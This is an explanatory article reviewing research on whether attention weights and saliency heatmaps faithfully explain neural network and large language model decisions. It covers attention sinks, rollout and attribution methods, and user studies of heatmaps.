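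Jain and Wallace showed that in many recurrent classifiers, a high attention weight does not establish that a word was responsible for the output. Their shuffling experiments alone would not have shown this, because if shuffling the weights leaves the output unchanged, the weights made little difference, but the highlighted word may still have affected the output through the hidden states. Their leave-one-out tests address that possibility more directly, because deleting a word also removes it from the encoder. The effects of deleting words agreed only weakly with the attention weights. Serrano and Smith add that even the hidden states with the highest weights are often not the ones the decision depends on.

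Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that training gives attention weights real information about the task, and that searching for alternative weights one text at a time overstates how freely the weights can vary. These findings are good reasons to reject the idea that the weights are meaningless, but they don't establish that an attention map is faithful, because none of the four tests shows that a particular network relied on the words its map highlights.

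A developer who wants to use attention maps therefore needs to test them on the network in question. A reasonable first step is to set all the attention weights equal in the trained network and see whether its predictions change. If they barely change, the differences between the weights can't explain much. If they do change, the developer can then check the highlighted words with a deletion test. The 2019 results suggest that a network is most likely to pass if it has no encoder or if its decisions depend on a few unmistakable words.

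## Do attention weights explain large language models?

Attention weights explain even less of a large language model's output than they did for the recurrent classifiers that researchers tested in 2019. The weights are part of the model's computation and can help a researcher work out what one component does. But an attention map leaves out most of the computation between the prompt and the answer, and the token with the highest weight often contributes almost nothing.

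### From one map to thousands

The 2019 classifiers had a single attention step, but each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own learned parameters. BERT-base, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 heads in all, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, those heads compute about 8 billion attention weights. A published attention map of such a model therefore shows either a few selected heads or an average of many.

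Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. Each head does the following:

1. It multiplies every token's hidden state by three sets of learned numbers to produce a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. In models that write text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.
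3. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the token's existing hidden state, which bypasses attention through a residual connection. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately, and the next layer repeats the process. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to predict the next token.

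An attention map shows only the weights from step 2. We can see what it leaves out by returning to the weights from the review "awful slow film" and supposing that each value contributes a single number after the layer transforms it.

| Token | Attention weight | Value contribution | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| slow | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0.245 |
| film | 0.090 | −0.5 | −0.045 |

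The map would highlight "awful", but "slow" adds nearly four times as much. Attention adds 0.267 in total. If the token's hidden state already held 2.0, the residual connection carries that forward, making the new total 2.267. The map doesn't show the 2.0 or what the feed-forward network does next.

As with the recurrent encoders of 2019, the words on a transformer's attention map are misleading labels, but a transformer mixes its tokens again in every layer. Each hidden state still stands for one word only in the first layer, so a head in layer 20 that attends to the position of "film" may be collecting information about "awful".

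### Attention sinks

Barbero and colleagues found that, in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on a marker that only signals the start of the text. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that collects attention like this regardless of its meaning. Sinks are more common in larger models of the same family. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 46% of attention heads give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

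Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is very small. A large weight multiplied by a small value adds almost nothing, so the head is effectively switched off. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens.

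Sinks also seem to stop a model from blending its tokens together too much. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma's hidden states without the start marker. They also found that small models trained on very short texts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on long texts developed many.

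The first token's meaning has little to do with why it attracts attention. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, observed that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention returns its own value unmixed. When they forced the 16th token of each text to do the same, the share of heads in Llama 2 7B that treated that token as a sink rose from under 1% to 84%. The share also rose in all four other models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. The start marker itself also has some effect, since it still attracted attention when they moved it to the 16th position.

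Leaving the attention sink out of a map and rescaling the other weights can make the map more misleading. Suppose a head gives 97% of its attention to the start marker, 2% to "awful" and 1% to everything else. Without the marker, "awful" would have 67% of the attention, and the map would show a strong focus on that word even though the head is nearly inactive.

The sink may also have some effect on the output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that small sink values can carry information, because the model adds roughly the same term to the output at every token. This is compatible with the switched-off account, since such a term can influence what the model writes without singling out any word.

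Developers can also prevent sinks by changing the model's design. Qiu and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so a head can reduce its output without a sink. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. One model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The resulting attention maps look more informative, but they don't show the gate, which can reduce a heavily weighted value to almost nothing.

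### Adding the value vectors

The simplest fix is to include the values. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) multiplies each token's transformed value vector by its attention weight and measures the length of the result. In the three-word example, this gives 0.067 for "awful", 0.245 for "slow" and 0.045 for "film", so "slow" correctly comes first.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives a lot of attention to punctuation and to a marker that separates passages. They found that these tokens contribute little, because their value vectors tend to be small where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the lengths of ordinary tokens' vectors did not systematically cancel the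 weights.

In a translation model, the researchers matched each English word to the German word with the highest score and compared these pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights alone and 25.0% with value vectors included. But the average over all layers was still 60.4%, so the improvement is useful only if you know which layer to look at.

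A length also has no direction, so the method gives "film" a score of 0.045 whether the word pushes the total up or down, and it can't show that two large contributions cancel each other out. It also describes only the attention step of a single layer.

A year later, the same group extended the calculation to the residual connection. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a token's new hidden state comes from other tokens. Layer normalisation, the last item in the table, rescales the hidden state.

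| What the calculation includes | Average share from other tokens in BERT-base |
|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Also layer normalisation | 18.8% |

About four-fifths of a layer's output for each token comes from that token's own previous hidden state. Judging by the weights alone, one would think the layer rebuilds the token almost entirely from its neighbours, so a map of one layer greatly exaggerates how much that layer changes. Attention still matters, because it is the only way for information to move between tokens, and small amounts add up over 12 layers.

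The calculation still stops before the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately but can amplify or suppress information that attention has brought in from other tokens. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the method to this step and finds that the network changes how much context each token carries. A model may also use information that was never in the prompt. Meng and colleagues locate the factual associations of GPT models mainly in the feed-forward layers, so an attention map of the prompt can't show where such a fact came from.

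### Following attention through the layers

A different repair deals with the mixing of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It traces the weights back through every layer to the original words:

1. Average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer.
2. Halve each weight, then add 0.5 to the weight each token gives itself, to represent the residual connection.
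3. Multiply the resulting tables of weights together, layer by layer.

When a two-layer model processes the text "not good", the word "good" might give 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself in the first layer, then 0.1 to "not" and 0.9 to itself in the second. In a map of the second layer, "not" would seem hardly to matter.

After step 2, the weights from "good" to "not" and to itself are 0.4 and 0.6 in the first layer, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. "Not" comes first and can attend only to itself, so its own weight is 1. Information from "not" can reach the final state of "good" directly in the second layer (0.05 × 1), or it can enter the state of "good" in the first layer and be carried through the second (0.95 × 0.4). The two routes add up to 0.43, more than four times the weight on the second layer's map.

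Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. However, on this task the first layer's raw weights, taken before much mixing had happened, did almost as well as rollout, with a correlation of 0.69. When the comparison used gradients instead of blanked-out words, the first layer scored 0.53 and rollout 0.54.

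The gain was also tiny in a transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema's alternative, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. Its correlation with gradients was 0.14, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as requiring too much computation for large language models.

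Rollout has three main limitations. It ignores the value vectors, so a token with a high weight and a tiny value vector gets full credit. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured a far lower share for attention. Finally, it ignores the output, so it produces the same map for every type of defect an image classifier has to choose between, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out.

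Attention sinks make rollout especially unreliable for models that write text. Suppose every token gives 80% of its attention to the start marker in each of 12 layers. Rollout halves that share, so in each layer 40% of the remaining weight moves to the marker and never leaves it. Only 0.6¹², or 0.2%, is left for all the words in the prompt. In models that write text, tokens usually can't attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema tested a model without this restriction and warned that their methods would favour early tokens in models that have it. When *AtMan* adapted rollout to a generative model, rollout's mean average precision on a question-answering dataset was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which alters the attention and records how the output changes.

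### Working back from the output

Rollout does not take the model's prediction into account, but methods that start from the output do. One is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bastings and Filippova describe for neural networks in general. It treats the output score as the total relevance, and a special backward pass divides this total among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, until it reaches the words. Each kind of layer has its own rule for dividing the relevance.

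The simplest rule divides relevance among the words in proportion to their contributions. In "awful slow film", attention adds 0.267, of which "awful" contributes 0.067, "slow" 0.245 and "film" −0.045. Ignoring the residual connection, one unit of relevance would be divided into 0.25 for "awful", 0.92 for "slow" and −0.17 for "film". Unlike the lengths of value vectors, these figures show that the contribution of "film" was opposite in sign to those of the other two words.

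Gradients can give the same information. In this example, the gradient of the total with respect to an attention weight equals the value contribution, which is 1.0 for "slow" and −0.5 for "film", so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the last column of the earlier table. Some researchers combine such gradients with relevance propagation to trace a particular prediction through all the layers.

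These methods also have gaps. If a rule treats the attention weights as fixed, it ignores what produced them. A word that caused a head to attend to "slow" but passed on no information itself would get no credit. Gradients can be close to zero when a model already gives its output a probability near 1, even for the words that raised that probability. Integrated gradients, a variant, addresses this by averaging the gradients over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, but the result depends on which blank input the researcher chooses.

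By this stage, the result depends mostly on the values, the gradients and the rules for dividing relevance. It is closer to a saliency map than to an attention map, and it needs the same tests of faithfulness.

### Does more attention change the output?

Another way to judge attention is to increase it and see whether the model behaves differently. Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They were studying whether function words, which they define to include articles, prepositions and punctuation, help a model carry context across a sentence. In all heads and layers, they added a fixed bonus to every function word's score before the softmax. The largest bonus raised attention to those words by 16 to 24%.

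This had no significant effect on GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, a result that Dangal and Shakya call preliminary. They conclude that function words matter because of the information in their hidden states, not because of how much attention they receive.

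An experiment with commas gives this some support. Adding commas between content words, roughly where clauses might divide, lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens away by 0.007, while adding random content words lowered it by 0.029. But the random words also went into random places, so placement may explain part of the difference.

The main result is weak evidence. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and each LLaMA result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens away, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 tokens or more. The paper also doesn't make clear what the percentage points measure, because it formally defines "degradation" only as a fall in attention, not in the quality of the predictions.

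The size of the rise is puzzling too. The largest bonus multiplies a function word's weight by about 7.4 relative to other words. If function words had started with a third of the attention, that bonus should have more than doubled their share. The 16 to 24% figure may therefore be an average that includes other words.

Dangal and Shakya also report that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts. Their figures at 80 tokens don't support this, because the models that had lost less attention retrieved the right name more often. OPT had lost 82% of its attention and succeeded 84% of the time, LLaMA-1B had lost 90% and succeeded 58.5% of the time, and GPT-2 had lost 92% and succeeded 10% of the time. But three models of different sizes can't establish a link. OPT's results alone support their claim better, since its success rate rose from 36% at 10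 tokens to 84% at 80 even as its attention fell, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

Even a flawless version of this experiment wouldn't show whether the model relied on the words that its own attention map highlights for a given answer, because the experiment only tests what happens when someone raises attention to a whole class of words.

### What individual heads do

Attention maps are more useful for finding out what a head does than for ranking the words in a prompt. Attention is the only route between tokens, so a weight of zero shows that a head passed nothing on from that position. A consistent pattern over many texts can suggest what the head does, as with the apostrophe head in Gemma.

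To confirm what a head does, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing it and checking what the model can no longer do. Voita and colleagues removed heads from translation models and found that a few specialised heads contributed most to the translations, while removing many of the others had little effect. Some heads therefore have identifiable roles, but a head can have a striking attention pattern and still make little difference to the output. Barbero and colleagues inferred the apostrophe head's role from its weights and values, so switching the head off would still be a useful test.

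Recent work tries to explain why a head attends where it does. It relies on a division of the head into two circuits, which the LessWrong post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* summarises. The query–key circuit determines where the head attends, and the output–value circuit determines what information it passes on. An attention map shows only the result of the query–key circuit, not the reason for it.

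In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic try to explain why an attention head attends to a particular token. They break hidden states down into features, which are components that a person can often describe in words. A head's score for a token is then a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. If the pair "verb that needs a subject" and "singular noun" contributes 5 to a score of 6, and everything else contributes 1, the researcher can say why the head attended to the noun. They add these contributions to attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the output, and which previously took the attention pattern as given.

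*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) splits how queries and keys match into a few readable parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes an attention head's behaviour as rules, each of which makes an output feature more or less likely when a certain combination appears in the text.

Methods such as attribution graphs come much closer to an explanation than a heatmap, because they give reasons as well as locations. But they treat the attention pattern as something that itself needs explaining. Their accuracy also depends on how well the features describe the hidden states, and an applicant refused a loan would need an expert to interpret the graph.

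### Can training make attention patterns faithful?

If ordinary attention is hard to read, developers could train a model to attend in more readable ways. Diederich (2025) claims to have done this in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*. The method divides a text into blocks of related words, such as "the neural network", and penalises the model during training when attention crosses from one block to another:

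loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + λ × attention between blocks

The most successful version keeps λ almost at zero in the early layers and raises it steeply to 1 in the last. Diederich trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a single book. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 7.57 to 7.87.

Diederich argues that the resulting attention patterns are faithful because they are the mechanism itself. But ordinary attention weights are also part of the mechanism, and that alone doesn't make a map of them faithful. The penalty changes which words the heads attend to, but it doesn't address the size of the value vectors, the residual connection or the feed-forward networks. By the last layer, 11 nearly unrestricted or partly restricted layers have already mixed the words together.

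The paper's "fidelity" score measures how much attention stays within the blocks, so it doesn't measure faithfulness either. Even on this score the effect is modest, with 0.194 for the favoured version and 0.119 for ordinary GPT-2. Diederich presents the low score as useful flexibility but also says that the method guarantees block-structured attention in the final layers, and these claims contradict each other. In the paper's example sentence, the score is 0.62 in the first layer, where there is no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, where the penalty is strongest.

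The same example shows how easily a reader can misinterpret such a map. The sentence describes a neural network that finds suspicious activity in a brain scan and triggers a safety alert. In the last layer, 58.4% of the full stop's attention goes to the block "The neural network", and Diederich concludes that the model bases its "final safety decision" mainly on the subject. But GPT-2 is only predicting what comes after the full stop, not making a safety decision. The block also contains the first token of the text, where attention sinks form, so much of that 58.4% may have nothing to do with neural networks.

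Training can make attention matter more to a model's output. Mohankumar and colleagues showed this for recurrent classifiers by changing the attention weights and measuring the effect on the output. Diederich reports no such intervention and acknowledges that people still need to evaluate whether the patterns help them. A fair test would remove the block that receives the most attention, compare the effect with removing other blocks, and repeat the comparison on ordinary GPT-2.

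## Do people understand a model better when shown a heatmap?

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can leave its reader with little understanding of the model, because it shows where the important information was but not how the model used it. In experiments, heatmaps have helped people notice that a model relies on something irrelevant, but they have helped much less with predicting what a model will do, especially when it makes mistakes. Most of this evidence concerns saliency maps of images, which some researchers call attention maps.

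### Where and why

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two look essentially the same. The husky map would therefore explain "flute" equally well, though someone who saw only that map might think it explained why the network chose "husky". Rudin labels the heatmaps attention maps in the figure but discusses them as saliency maps in the text.

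The resemblance has two possible explanations. The network may use the same part of the photograph for both labels, but in different ways. Or the maps may not accurately show what the network uses, since saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, as Rudin points out. Better methods could solve only the second problem. Rudin also criticises researchers for demonstrating their methods only on the correct label, because readers then never see that the map for a wrong label looks just as convincing.

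One problem is that people use the same heatmap to answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and finds no consensus on which kind a saliency map should answer. The second question includes a foil, Shih-tzu, and Miller considers foils essential to most everyday explanations. A map that highlights the dog's ears answers that question only if the reader can work out how a husky's ears differ from a Shih-tzu's.

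The reader therefore has to infer why a highlighted feature mattered. Suppose a heatmap of a loan application highlights "nine open accounts". Two applicants could read the map correctly and still respond in opposite ways. One might conclude that she has too many accounts and close two, while the other might think that the bank wants a longer credit record and open a tenth.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, observed people filling this gap in different ways. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions, for example about the quality of a wine, from five attributes. When bars showed only how important each attribute was, the students used three strategies:

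- Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the most important attributes.
- Some guessed which way each attribute pushed the decision and added up the effects.
- Some looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the wine's actual values, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues consider a flawed approach.

When the bars also showed direction, everyone who used them added up the effects. The study used bar charts, not heatmaps, but a map of attention weights leaves out direction too. Showing direction would at least tell the first applicant whether her nine accounts had counted against her.

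### Testing an accurate map

Nobody knows for certain what a real network relied on, so it is hard to study what people learn from a faithful map of one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating the AI. Their 200 online participants saw wavy lines that the AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained a short stretch with an added peak (Class A) or valley (Class B), hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that determined the class, but participants had to discover for themselves to look for a peak or valley there.

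Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighting so that it only partly covered the correct stretch.

| Overlap between the highlighting and the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
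| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an average score of 50%. The map's accuracy clearly matters, since participants with the two worst maps did little better than guessing, although the difference between the two best was inconclusive. But an accurate map wasn't enough. The average of 69% combines 23 people who got at least 16 of 20 answers right with 28 who did worse, many of them near chance. Only 12 of the 23 higher scorers could describe the rule correctly.

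People were also poor judges of what they had learned. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with accurate maps.

Baer and colleagues' experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show how much an accurate map helps compared with no map. Some lines were also ambiguous, so a perfect score may have been impossible. But the rule was far simpler than anything a real network computes, and most participants still couldn't describe it after seeing 40 accurate maps.

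### Akula and Zhu's bird experiment

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, compared people shown heatmaps with people shown no explanation. Jain and Wallace had questioned whether attention is faithful, but Akula and Zhu asked whether even faithful attention would help people. They recruited 180 people from a university's psychology pool, none with a background in computer vision or deep learning, and randomly divided them into nine groups. All the groups studied VGG-16, a network that identified birds in photographs.

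Five groups saw heatmaps, each made by a different method:

- CAM and Grad-CAM highlight the regions that supported the answer, using the network's late layers.
- LIME scores patches of the picture, and layer-wise relevance propagation scores individual pixels.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the picture.

Three groups saw other kinds of explanation. TCAV estimates how much a concept people recognise, such as stripes, mattered to the network's answer. CEM identifies what had to be present in the picture and what had to be absent for the network to give that answer. Counterfactual visual explanations (CVE) show what would have to change for the network to choose a different answer. The ninth group saw only the pictures and the network's predictions.

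After this introduction, participants predicted whether the network would classify further pictures correctly. Akula and Zhu's "trust" scores measure how well these predictions matched the network's performance. Suppose the network gets ten pictures right and ten wrong. A participant who expects success on eight of the first ten and failure on three of the others scores 80% for justified positive trust and 30% for justified negative trust. Someone who always expects success scores 100% and 0%. "Reliance" is proportional to the sum of the two scores, so the first participant does slightly better, with a sum of 110 against 100.

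The heatmap groups didn't differ significantly from the group with no explanation on trust and reliance. The groups that saw TCAV and CVE did significantly better than the heatmap groups. Participants also rated their explanations from 0 to 9.

| Average rating | Five heatmap methods | TCAV, CEM and CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.5 to 2.1 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 1.1 to 2.4 | 5.95 to 8.1 |
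| Appropriate detail | 1.5 to 3.4 | 6.5 to 6.9 |
| Confidence | 2.8 to 4.8 | 4.1 to 5.3 |
| Understandability | 3.1 to 4.5 | 5.3 to 5.5 |
| Accuracy | 2.9 to 4.1 | 4.9 to 5.2 |

Akula and Zhu found a large gap in usefulness but no significant differences in confidence, understandability or accuracy. Participants may have disliked the heatmaps because they gave too little information, not because they were hard to read. That explanation would fit Rudin's argument, but ratings alone can't establish it.

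In another test, participants compared the reliability of three networks. Akula and Zhu used only pictures that all three had classified correctly, so people had to judge from the explanations. Heatmaps again did no better than no explanation, and CVE did best. They also report that reliance grew more slowly over several sessions with heatmaps than with no explanation, but that experiment had only eight participants.

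The title claims more than the evidence supports. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the paper gives no trust or reliance figures to help estimate how large that benefit might be. The study also covers only one task. Most importantly, "attention" in the title means saliency maps. VGG-16 has no attention weights to display, and Akula and Zhu assumed, based on earlier research, that their maps were faithful. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about the attention maps that Jain and Wallace tested.

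### When heatmaps help people predict a model

An easier task might have produced a larger difference between groups, and other researchers have found some benefits. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of those examples. The people who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045).

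That is an improvement of less than one photograph in 14. Even with the maps, people predicted only 49.2% of the cases where the network detected an animal that wasn't there, and 43.8% of the cases where it missed one. Participants in general expected the network to be right far more often than it was.

The maps did change what people noticed. Participants who saw them were more likely to mention legs, tails and outlines, and less likely to mention the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that this may sometimes make people's understanding worse. A network may miss a horse because the whole photograph is too dark, but a map can't show this by highlighting one part of it. A map also can't easily show that the network failed to find something it needed.

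*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found a much larger benefit, but only for some tasks. Its experiments with 1,150 people recruited online covered three classifiers. The first distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

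Participants studied 15 pictures with the classifier's decisions, in three sessions. Some also saw heatmaps made by one of six methods. After each session, they predicted the classifier's decisions on new pictures without any maps. A control group saw maps of visually prominent regions, made without using the classifier. The table shows the share of correct predictions after the last session.

| Classifier | No map | Unrelated map | Six heatmap methods |
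|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

Grad-CAM gave the best result for huskies and wolves. Three of the six methods were significantly better than no map for those animals, and three were for the leaves, but none was for the foxes.

Colin and colleagues think the explanation is that a heatmap shows where in an image the classifier is responding, but not what it is responding to there. If a map highlights snow behind a wolf, almost anyone can guess what the classifier is using. If it highlights a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to a pointed tip, a broad base or something else. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions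 were more alike. This correlation across three tasks doesn't test the explanation directly, but the same explanation may also account for why Akula and Zhu's participants learned so little about birds.

The faithfulness scores of the six methods, by contrast, didn't predict which ones would help. This doesn't necessarily contradict Baer and colleagues' finding that less accurate maps are less useful. They changed only the position of the highlighting, sometimes by nearly half its width, whereas the six methods also differed in how detailed and complicated their maps looked, and a faithful map can be too complicated to learn from.

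Results in the broader literature are just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which included a comparison without explanations. Of these, 55.3% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70.2% found no effect in at least one, and 29.8% found that the maps made people do worse. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies had several results, and they don't show how large the effects were. In all the studies that combined heatmaps with information about what the model had recognised, such as similar pictures, the combination worked better than a heatmap alone.

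### Better decisions without better understanding

Some experiments test instead whether people do their own jobs better with a heatmap. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two randomised experiments, one with factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and one with radiologists looking for lesions in chest X-rays. In both, people who saw a heatmap along with an AI system's assessment did better than those who saw only the assessment.

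Both jobs are largely about knowing where to look. Müller argues that heatmaps are most likely to help with this kind of task, and that research on simpler visual cues supports the idea. A circle drawn around a suspected lesion might help a radiologist just as much, yet it shows nothing about how the AI system found the lesion. So better performance doesn't prove that people understand the system better.

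Heatmaps may not help when the difficulty of a task isn't knowing where to look. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. People working alone solved 24.6% of them. Groups that saw an AI system's answers, which were right 60% of the time, solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a heatmap made no significant difference. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

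Cohen and colleagues also had 27 people answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI system's answer, and after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or a written one. The system's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%. Raising confidence without improving accuracy is a problem for anyone who needs to notice when the system is wrong.

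Müller also found that, in studies of heatmaps alone, people tended to infer that a model was right when its map highlighted an informative part of the picture, and some then repeated the model's mistakes. In one medical study, heatmaps helped doctors diagnose a disease when it was present but also led them to see it in healthy patients.

### Finding a model that uses the wrong evidence

The best defence of heatmaps is that knowing which part of an image a model uses is sometimes enough. If a heatmap shows that a classifier identifies horses from a photographer's watermark, the developer knows to fix the training data, even without knowing exactly how the classifier processes the watermark.

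Ribeiro and colleagues, the creators of LIME, gave an early demonstration of this idea with the husky and wolf classifier, which they deliberately trained on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it. People trusted the classifier less after seeing the heatmaps, as Alqaraawi and colleagues recount. Ribeiro and colleagues' study had no comparison group, but a later experiment by Colin and colleagues did, and it confirmed that heatmaps help people discover the bias. Müller likewise found that the evidence for heatmaps is most consistent when the task is to detect a bias or bug.

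The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on pictures in which one class has a marker in the corner. The network classifies 98.0% of marked test pictures correctly, but only 63.0% of unmarked ones. On marked pictures, the strongest point falls in that corner in 96% of gradient-based saliency maps and in all Grad-CAM maps. A developer who looked at a few of these maps would soon suspect that the network relies on the marker.

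On unmarked pictures, the figures are 56% and 92%. Grad-CAM therefore usually highlights an empty corner, and the developer has to work out that the network is checking for a marker that isn't there. According to the textbook, such tools can reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check". In the textbook's own test, whoever planted the marker knows which corner to look at, but developers rarely have that advantage.

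People can also miss a shortcut that they have been asked to look for. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the 2017 paper that introduced TCAV, an experiment with 50 people tested whether saliency maps showed them which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. According to Müller, the question was whether the classifier relied on the picture itself or on its caption. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Much of this was due to the maps, because whenever one of the two methods tested gave people the right idea, the other gave them the wrong one. That would keep the average near 50% however carefully people looked.

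Heatmaps also help people more with some faults than with others. In a study that Müller describes, they helped people judge models that had learned a misleading association, such as one between wolves and snow, but not models trained on wrongly labelled pictures. A network that has learned the wrong name for an animal may still base its answer on the right part of the animal.

### How much expertise does the reader need?

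Spotting a shortcut requires knowledge of the subject more than knowledge of neural networks. Colin and colleagues' online participants could tell that snow is not part of a wolf. Fewer people would know whether a faint patch on an X-ray is a sign of disease or was produced by the equipment, and a doctor may be able to judge that better than the engineer who built the classifier.

Technical knowledge helps people follow up on what a heatmap shows. In interviews that Müller reviews, AI developers described using heatmaps to form hypotheses about a model's weaknesses and then test them. They can collect maps for many pictures, remove a suspicious feature and retrain the model. But despite their experience, they were still prone to confirmation bias. Some found an apparent fault in a few examples and stopped looking for other faults.

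Few studies have directly tested how much expertise matters. Müller found only one that compared people with different levels of subject knowledge and two that compared levels of AI expertise. In the first, more experienced radiologists benefited from finely detailed maps, while less experienced ones did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with colours that stood for "fracture" and "no fracture". In the other two, AI experts relied on heatmaps more than novices did when looking for bugs, but gained no more from them than laypeople did when classifying everyday pictures.

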